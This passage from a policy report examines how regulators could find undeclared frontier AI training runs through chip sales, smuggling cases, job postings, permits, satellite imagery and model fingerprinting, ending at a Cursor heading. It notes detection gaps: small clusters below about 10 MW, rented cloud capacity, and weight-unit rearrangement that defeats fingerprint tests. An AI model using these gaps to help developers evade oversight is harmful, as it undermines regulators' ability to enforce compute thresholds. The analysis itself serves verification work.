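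The case of Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, involved false shipping papers. The plea deal covers 1,776 H100 chips believed to have reached China. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in connection with 400 older A100 chips bought through a company that called itself an estate agent. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments in that case.

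Inspections do not always work. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled, so the visit apparently did not stop the sale.

Private messages and tips can reveal chip smuggling that doesn't show up in the paperwork. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages about shipments to China and Russia. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously*, 2026).

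Public documents alone reveal little. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese government purchasing records and found 56 restricted chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and they cover only a tiny fraction of the several hundred thousand chips that Epoch estimates.

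### Developers that buy their chips legally

A developer that buys chips legally in its own country should be easier to trace than a smuggler. It can order from Nvidia or a server maker in its own name, and the supplier has no reason to falsify the invoice. Epoch was able to attribute most of the world's stock of AI chips to owners without any power to demand records. An authority with that power would probably learn about most large domestic buyers if it asked the main server makers to list every customer with more than 800 H100-equivalents.

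A regulator looking for undeclared training runs would have much less reason to suspect any particular chip owner than smuggling investigators would. Those investigators could look for chips in the wrong country, payments from an unexpected source, or a buyer with nowhere to put its servers. But if a Texan company pays for 2,000 H100s from a Texan bank and installs them in Texas, nothing in the records looks odd. The purchase is lawful, and so is the undeclared training unless the developer had a duty to declare it. A regulator therefore can't use the smuggling estimates to work out what share of undeclared training runs it would catch.

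Smuggling cases show that a large cluster of AI chips can change hands without any authority noticing. One seller in China told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips. A domestic developer that wanted to stay off a registry could also buy through intermediaries, though it would need more people to keep quiet and would probably pay more. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

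The Chip Security Act would do little to track chips sold within the United States, because its location checks apply to exports and to transfers abroad. It would not cover a Californian developer that bought chips from a Californian server maker. An AI regulator would need its own legal right to see sales records.

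## Job postings, building permits and satellite images

A regulator without access to sales records can still use information that anyone can read or buy. AI companies advertise jobs, raise money and publish research, while large data centres need permits and are visible in satellite images. These sources provide company names and data centre addresses, but the records that connect the two, such as leases and cloud contracts, are mostly private.

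### Looking for developers

A company that wants to train a large model has to hire people who know how, and its job postings often describe the work in detail. A posting for an engineer who has kept a training run going across thousands of chips suggests that the company trains on that scale or hopes to, since a company that only builds products on other developers' models has little need for that experience. Postings can also reveal where a data centre is. Scher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a data centre depends on operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as researchers, and an employer may have to advertise for some of these locally.

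Staff profiles on networking sites show where people worked before. If six people leave the pretraining team of a well-known laboratory within a few months and all list the same unfamiliar employer, an analyst would want to know what that employer does. But neither profiles nor job postings are good evidence of a particular training run, because start-ups also recruit for work they only hope to do later.

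Funding announcements and company accounts help to rule companies out. An American company that raises money privately usually has to file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, naming its executives and the amount it is raising. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish their spending on equipment. An analyst can compare these sums with the cost of a training run:

cost ≈ training compute × price per chip-hour ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

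The start-up's run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million. A company that has raised only $3 million probably hasn't done either, unless a cloud company gave it free computing time. The analyst would need to lower these figures as newer chips make each operation cheaper.

Research papers and model repositories, the websites where developers publish models for download, can be much more precise. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model lists 37 billion parameters used per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The report also lists about 2.8 million chip-hours, which fits the same total if the chips averaged a third of their 16-bit peak speed. An official could therefore place V3 below the EU's threshold without asking DeepSeek.

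Some developers publish a model without saying how much data they trained it on, but the model's files still show how many parameters it has. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP. Several developers have trained on more tokens than that, so the regulator would have good reason to ask how many were used.

However, a developer that is hiding a model will not upload it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitoring published research could work against rule-breakers who are not trying to hide, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already collects scientific literature as part of its checks on nuclear programmes. Such monitoring may still be worthwhile for AI laws, because some unregistered developers will be companies that never learned they had to register and so have no reason to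 keep their papers secret.

To combine these sources, the analyst would start with every company that shows any of the signs, then remove those that could not afford a run above the threshold and those that had already declared a model. The analyst would rank the rest by how many independent signs each one showed. For example, a company that has raised $60 million, hired several former pretraining staff and advertised for cluster engineers, but has released only a small model, is a better lead than a richer company that sells office software. The regulator could write to the companies at the top of the list, which costs almost nothing, and ask each whether it had trained a model above the threshold. Some would be trading firms or drug developers with a lawful use for the same skills.

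Public records have exposed an AI developer before it announced itself. In April 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk had set up a company called X.AI in Nevada the previous month, according to a state filing that listed him as its director. Musk did not announce xAI until July. The filing revealed that the company existed, but not what it was training. Journalists also follow Musk's businesses more closely than almost anyone else's, so this case doesn't show how often the method would find an obscure start-up. Only two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring where AI researchers work.

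### What a similar search found in nuclear trade

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons provide a better-measured example of such a search. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot project by C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. The project tested whether analysts could find unknown front companies using only commercially available trade records, which name the sender and recipient of each shipment.

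C4ADS tried one method on Pakistan, starting with 55 organisations that the American or Japanese government had identified as buying for the country's nuclear programme. It found all the foreign companies that had supplied these buyers, then looked for the suppliers' other Pakistani customers. From about 36,000 shipments, C4ADS identified 3,080 new "entities of concern". The US Commerce Department restricts exports to organisations on its Entity List, and during the research it added at least six that C4ADS had rated particularly high-risk.

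Six out of 3,080 is about 0.2%. The true share of offenders could be higher, since the government does not list every company it suspects. But no agency could investigate 3,080 companies closely, so the analysts had to rank them, for example by how many of the suspect suppliers each had used.

The pilot also tested an autoencoder, a program that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The engineers trained it on ordinary shipments, leaving out those of companies with reported links to a weapons programme. The program reconstructs familiar shipments well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the analysts looked at the shipments with the largest errors. From 4.3 million records they obtained 50 leads, and the Commerce Department listed four of those companies during the project. That 8% rate is good for such a search, although the department may have had its own evidence against the four.

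One of the 50 was a company about half an hour from a nuclear research laboratory and enrichment plant. It had bought lathes, valves and heat exchangers, and investigators found no trace of its business online or in company registers. It had never traded with any of the known offenders, so the analysts' manual search had missed it.

Other parts of the pilot were probably just as useful to a regulator. The same company often appears in trade records under several spellings, so a program that considered addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names found about twice as many shipments by known offenders as a search on names alone. In one week's data, it flagged 46 of 6,179 shipments, and an analyst needed about an hour to check them and discard two false alarms. Screening by product code was nearly useless for finding new offenders because the codes were too broad.

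An AI regulator could copy the method by starting with declared developers and looking for other customers of their specialised suppliers, but it would probably get weaker results. The NTI and C4ADS analysts had dozens of known offenders to learn from, while an AI regulator would begin with few or none. Thousands of lawful businesses also buy AI servers, so sharing a supplier with OpenAI is hardly suspicious. The trade records used in the pilot would not cover domestic sales. The pilot also measured only the rate of useful leads, not how many front companies it missed, so its detection rate is unknown.

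### What makes a large data centre visible

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which a data centre has to release outdoors. Cooling equipment is therefore the best clue in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is more likely to be a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or finer, but seeing the small fans on some cooling units requires about 30 centimetres or finer.

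Building permits often contain details that satellite images cannot show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so in the United States an operator normally needs an air-quality permit, and the documents give the number and capacity of the generators. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate a site's peak power, but has found that the largest new sites increasingly install less backup than they would need to run at full capacity. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, though the name does not always reveal which company is behind the project. Google negotiated for a data centre in Midlothian, Texas, through a company called Sharka LLC, the Washington Post reported in 2019.

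Because operators need permits before they build, a regulator could learn of a large site well before any training there. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. But local governments differ in what they publish, and in many countries the documents are not online. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking suppliers' statements and filings, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Epoch AI has used such statements, including those of the building contractor Mortenson about its work on Hyperion, a very large Meta site in Louisiana.

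Heat can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a working data centre to stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks is probably fine enough to pick out useful features of a site. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but it has also found signs of activity in ordinary satellite pictures, which are cheaper. It judged that one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, based partly on coloured streaks that the moving cooling fans left in the picture.

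An electricity company could look for customers whose demand stays high and steady day and night, since demand from most commercial buildings falls in the evening. But this search would also pick up smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with about 10,275 megawatts (MW) of combined capacity, and that some sites are as large as 500 MW. A data centre that generates its own power may not appear in the electricity company's records. To distinguish training from other computing by its pattern of power use, a regulator needs much finer measurements from a meter at a site it already knows about.

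### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from its cooling equipment. It built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating the number and size of the fans to the heat each unit can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak power ratio

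IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The peak power ratio accounts for the site's other electricity use, including cooling. Epoch usually sets this ratio at 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for others.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

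The last step is to divide by the power that each chip accounts for:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, but a server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch adds 14% for other IT equipment, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts per chip. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would then need about 2.9 megawatts of IT power, and one of 20,000 would need about 29 megawatts. If Epoch does not know which chips a site contains, it infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

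The product specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, Epoch's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, but it had used some of those values to adjust the model, so errors may be larger at new sites. Misidentifying the equipment is a more serious problem. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausibly high for a building of that size.

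An error of 20% or even 40% in a capacity estimate matters little to a regulator deciding whether a site could exceed a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's capacity as about 199,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilisation. With half that capacity, the same run would still take only about four weeks.

### How much the public map covers

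Epoch AI's map opened in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. It later reached 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak electricity demand. On 3 December, Epoch estimated that the map covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

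Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier version of Epoch's map, which located only 15% of the world's AI computing power. They attribute this to the mapping effort being aimed only at large facilities. The map's later growth supports their explanation, because much of the missing computing power was in sites that Epoch had not yet got to. The map still gives priority to large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so a data centre missing from it is not necessarily hidden.

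The coverage figure is less encouraging for a regulator looking for an undisclosed site, because Epoch usually starts from a tip. For example, it learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and read that some were in Madison County. Its researchers then searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found some sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres they noticed while looking for Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

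A data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows why a tip matters so much. The Federation of American Scientists found a satellite image of the site from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. It shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. This was the start of a 100 MW data centre, but an analyst could not have known that from the image alone at the time.

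Once the location was known, satellite images could be used to check the company's statements about construction. Khazna reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that workers had not yet finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It concludes that satellite images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding data centres whose location is unknown, and that even very large ones may look too generic to identify.

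Images can also reveal a breach of the rules. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The case is a good model for checking a declaration, because the permit specified a number and the turbines were outdoors where anyone could count them. Training compute can't be checked this way, because a developer could double the length of a run without changing anything visible from above.

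### Detection by size of site

Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in the test sample but missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis.

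They extend the result with evidence on how operators cool buildings of different sizes. The table gives their breaking points, using their rounded figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Can an observer find it? | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and it is difficult to conceal | Very large cooling plant and power supply |
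| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, if nobody is concealing it | Cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The difference between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes from the economics of cooling. Large, ground-mounted cooling towers make financial sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside such a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower of any kind, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead, and nearly a fifth of American commercial floor space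 is in buildings with central chillers. At 0.1 MW, a site needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of commercial buildings have.

Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for officials to examine one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses have similar demand. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace and can photograph only the outside of a building. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

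The table is probably too optimistic about sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may sit in existing buildings without the usual features. Epoch AI warns that it could miss many sites below 100 MW. It also describes a standard Amazon design that can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, but expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power.

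Clymer's classifier would also have to sort through about 5.9 million commercial buildings to search the whole United States, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not give its false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, analysts would have 5,900 false leads to check. They could reduce that number by looking only at buildings with high electricity use, if power companies cooperated.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, though an AI regulator might not have their help.

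The 20,000-chip cluster, which is big enough to reach California's legal threshold, is well above the size at which Clymer's classifier found everything, at 29 MW. The start-up's 2,000 chips are enough to reach the EU's threshold, but at 2.9 MW, their cluster is in the range where the classifier found nothing. Satellite images may therefore help to enforce a threshold at California's level, but they are a poor way to find a developer that has only just crossed the EU's.

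Even the larger cluster will become harder to see as chips improve. Epoch expects the Omaha site to hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2028, about 0.44 kW each. At that rate, 20,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 9 MW. With less efficient chips, the same computing capacity needs more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, so a cluster of 20,000 there would need about 42 MW. A breaking point stated in megawatts therefore has to be recalculated for each generation of chips.

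### What a found site leaves unknown

Finding a data centre does not establish that anyone has trained a model there. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Images taken during construction can show where the rows of equipment will go, which helps estimate capacity, but once the roof is on, images cannot show the chips or what they are running. Permits usually describe the buildings and generators but not the software that will run there.

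It is also often unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the Omaha chips but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as only a "speculative" user. When a developer rents from a cloud company, the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. A start-up that rents 2,000 chips inside a much larger data centre adds nothing a satellite could detect, even if the data centre has been on the public map for years. Site searches are useful mainly for finding developers that build their own data centres or take over a whole site.

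Information about how a site will be used usually comes from people involved in the project. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia and to use them for inference, with no current plans for training, according to TechNode (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that the reports come from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek. Analysts could use satellite images to follow the construction and estimate the number of chips from the cooling equipment, but they could not confirm that the chips were being used for inference or tell if DeepSeek later switched them to training.

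A regulator that finds an unfamiliar site can ask the owner who uses it and for what, then compare the answer with other evidence. Baker and colleagues describe a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, which an inspector would find hard to believe. Timing is harder to check. At 40% utilisation, the chips in Omaha could perform 10^25 operations in about a day and a half, and a satellite image from the following week would look the same whether or not they had done so.

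## Identifying an undeclared model by its weights and outputs

Once a developer sells or publishes a model, officials can examine it without having to find the data centre. If the developer has declared nothing, officials need to know whether it trained the model from scratch and how large the training run was. They also need to check any claim that the developer only adapted someone else's model.

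Adapting a model usually takes far less compute than training one, so a developer that has a capable model but declared no training run has a convenient explanation in saying it adapted an existing model. Even if that is true, the developer may still have to notify regulators. Erben and colleagues recommend that a company building on another's model notify the European Commission once it is reasonably certain that the original and additional training will together exceed the threshold. To calculate that total, an official must first know which model the new one came from.

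A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights (parameters) or outputs that reveals the model's origin. Unlike a watermark, which a developer adds to recognise its own model later, a fingerprint arises unintentionally, so it may also be present in models whose makers would prefer to stay unknown.

### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models had separate random starts. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, whose order is set by the random starting numbers. Further training changes the units but normally preserves their order. If model B came from model A, the first unit in B should still resemble the first unit in A, but if B had its own random start, its first unit is just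 as likely to resemble the 4,000th unit in A.

For two models of the same design, the test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar each unit in a layer of one model is to each unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the greatest total similarity.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, where h is the number of units:

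   r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

4. Convert r into a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

Suppose a layer had only four units. If each unit paired with its counterpart, all the differences would be zero and r would be 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 paired with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences would add up to 10 and r would be 0.

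Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 published models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent, Llama 2. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

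The p-values are exact as long as one of the two developers trained its model in the usual way, whatever the other did. A regulator can therefore choose its false-alarm rate. With a cut-off of one in a million, the test would wrongly link about one in a million pairs of independently trained models.

The test has no such guarantee of detecting related models. A developer can defeat it by rearranging a model's units without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs the units twice, using two different parts of the layer's calculation. A developer must rearrange both parts the same way to keep the model working, so the two pairings still agree in related models. This version gave values close to zero for every related pair the researchers tested, including models with a layer they had retrained from scratch. For the 141 independent pairs, the values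 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, though nobody has proved that they always will be. The second version also works on models of different designs, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in a smaller model.

Other weight comparisons are less dependable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several fingerprints on models derived from Llama 2 7B. Two of them, which compare parameters directly, weakened after extensive further training, and one of these showed almost no similarity after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. A newer fingerprint matched all the further-trained models almost perfectly and remained stable after pruning.

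These tests were mostly designed to catch developers who copy a model and call it their own. A developer hiding a training run instead wants its model to look like an adaptation of an existing model, and rearranging the units would not help with that. If the developer names a parent model and a robust test finds no trace of it, officials have good reason to doubt the claim.

A developer might honestly describe a new model as "based on" an older one if it was distilled, meaning trained on the older model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent because the new model started from its own random weights. Their classification is more useful to a regulator, since the developer did carry out its own training run.

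### Comparing answers

Many companies sell access to a model without publishing its weights. An investigator can then only send it questions and study the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that an adapted model often continues a text with the same word as its parent. Their test sends short random prompts to both models and calculates:

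agreement = prompts with the same next token ÷ total prompts

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the researchers use a baseline of how often the suspect model agrees with control models that are not its parents. They report a family link only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with any control, by more than chance would explain.

In an evaluation on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were correct. Using more prompts found more of the derived models but also produced more wrong links, because the test picked up weak similarities between unrelated models.

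The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls drawn at random, 55% of the reported links were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied one. Two independent medical models may often agree because both were trained on medical data, so using general chatbots as controls would make them look related. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy further training on large, diverse data can make a derived model too different from its parent for the test to detect the link.

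*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gets more information from far fewer questions by looking for shared mistakes. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the possible parent answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. It then asks the suspect model each question several times with the options reordered, so that a tendency to choose "B" doesn't count as a match. The score is the share of answers that match the parent's. In one example, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately developed Qwen model did so on 10.

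The researchers compared 770 pairs of models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method detected 87.8% of the 98 related pairs, which included models changed by further training, merging and compression. Four older methods detected between 7% and 19%, with Nikolić and colleagues' method among those at 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in how the questions were formatted for each model. When all the models received the same plain format, the best older method detected 82% and the new one 90%. Hidden instructions and other settings that companies add to their products made little difference to the new method, which detected 93.5% of related pairs in a separate test with these changes.

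Comparing 200 undeclared models with 20 possible parents means testing 4,000 pairs. If nearly all of those pairs were unrelated, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 40 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues say that their scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement. Neither they nor Nikolić and colleagues tested the method against developers who were trying to defeat it, and most of the models they studied were much smaller than one trained with 10^25 FLOP.

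An answers-only test can also be exact if the original developer helps. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests based on the order in which the original model saw its training data. The tester needs to know that order for at least part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The tests also require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or training several extra models. A developer that suspects someone of copying its model may be willing to run these tests, but a regulator would have to persuade or compel the developer to share its records of the training order.

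All of these methods need a candidate parent to compare with the suspect. If no known model matches, the suspect may have come from an undeclared training run or from a model that the investigators did not have.

### Estimating compute from performance

To find out how much compute went into a model, an official might start from how well it performs. Researchers have found that performance tends to improve predictably as training compute grows, and they call the formulas that describe this scaling laws. A simplified version for one benchmark, or standard test, is:

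score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The values of a and b come from models whose compute is known. Running the formula backwards gives an estimate for a model whose compute is secret:

training compute = 10^((score − a) ÷ b)

Suppose that models trained with 10^24 FLOP score 50 on average, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The estimate for a new model that scores 65 would then be about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But if models with the same compute often score five points above or below their average, the plausible range runs from 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, to 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold.

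The estimate becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If a year of progress cuts the compute needed for a given score to a third, a formula fitted to last year's models would overstate the new model's compute threefold. The true figure in the example would then be about 1.1 × 10^25. If the formula were two years out of date, the true figure would be about 3.5 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. The official could refit the formula to recent models, but few leading developers still publish how much compute they use.

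Distillation causes a similar error because a small model can acquire abilities that a larger one needed far more compute to learn. Erben and colleagues name data generated by other models as one reason the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. Another is that many models now use extra computation for each answer. The same model may score higher when it uses more computation per answer, although its training compute has not changed.

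By McCandlish's account, some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 stayed below California's threshold, so an official who assumed that only a run above it could advance the frontier would have wrongly suspected Anthropic of hiding runs. Officials could also miss a run above the threshold, since a developer that wastes a lot of compute can end up with a mediocre model that attracts no attention.

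Testing what a model knows may be a more reliable way to estimate its size than testing how well it reasons. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of parameters in a closed model from its answers to 1,400 factual questions, some of them very obscure. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, so it has to store it, and storing more facts takes more parameters. The researchers fitted their formula to 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. When they left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two.

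An official who knew the exact parameter count would still need the number of training tokens to calculate training compute. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training compute depends mainly on these active parameters, but the questions give a more accurate estimate of the total. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, so a calculation based on its total size would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

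Performance and knowledge tests can help an official decide which developers to write to first. They are too imprecise to show that a particular model exceeded a legal threshold, unless their estimate is many times higher than the threshold.

### Huawei's Pangu and the Korean models

Public disputes over models' origins have tested some of these methods in less orderly conditions. On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. In the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights varied in four parts of each layer. This gave four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last, which they compared across models.

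The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7. The group accused Huawei of turning a Qwen model into a mixture of experts, and showed that the curves had stayed similar when Alibaba did this to an earlier Qwen model. The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business outlet TMTPost.

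Huawei's laboratory denied the accusation the next day, saying it had not built its model by further training another company's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, though The Decoder found an archived copy. No court, regulator or independent laboratory appears to have settled the question.

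The evidence justified a closer look but did not prove copying. The comparison covered only twelve models, too few to establish how often unrelated models would score above 0.9. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so models developed in similar ways can apparently come close to the Pangu figure. The copyright notice showed that Huawei had used some of Alibaba's code, which is common with openly licensed software and does not mean Huawei used the weights.

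The dispute also had little bearing on how much compute Huawei had used. Huawei's documentation reported training on 13 trillion tokens, which HonestAGI took as a sign that its fingerprint could survive extensive further training. Even if all 72 billion of Pangu's parameters had been active for every token, the run would have taken about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate is the same whether Huawei started from random weights or from Qwen's.

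In a South Korean dispute six months later, a bad measurement led to a false accusation. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government project that required entrants to build their own models. Ko's evidence was a similarity of 0.99 between certain scaling weights in the two models.

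Ko's measure, cosine similarity, compares the overall direction of two lists of numbers. These scaling weights are mostly positive and close together, so almost any two lists point in nearly the same direction. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* subtracted the average from each list and measured again. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, while a model that really was derived from GLM still scored about 1.0. An unrelated Microsoft model had also scored 0.99 against Solar on the original measure, so including that comparison at the start would have shown Ko that a score of 0.99 was not evidence of derivation.

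Before this correction, on 2 January, Upstage showed its training logs and saved copies of the model from different stages of training to about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reported. The science ministry still ordered an extra round of verification, according to KoreaTechDesk. Upstage advanced to the second round of the project on 15 January, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

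Another entrant, Naver Cloud, was eliminated the same day because its model used Qwen's image-processing component with the weights unchanged. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry's position was that teams could use open-source designs but had to start from fresh weights and train them on their own data. Naver admitted using the component and accepted the decision, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. Because the rule concerned where the weights came from, the ministry could decide the case from the origin of one component. Under a compute threshold, it would have had to find out how much training Naver had done.

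### Cursor's use of Kimi

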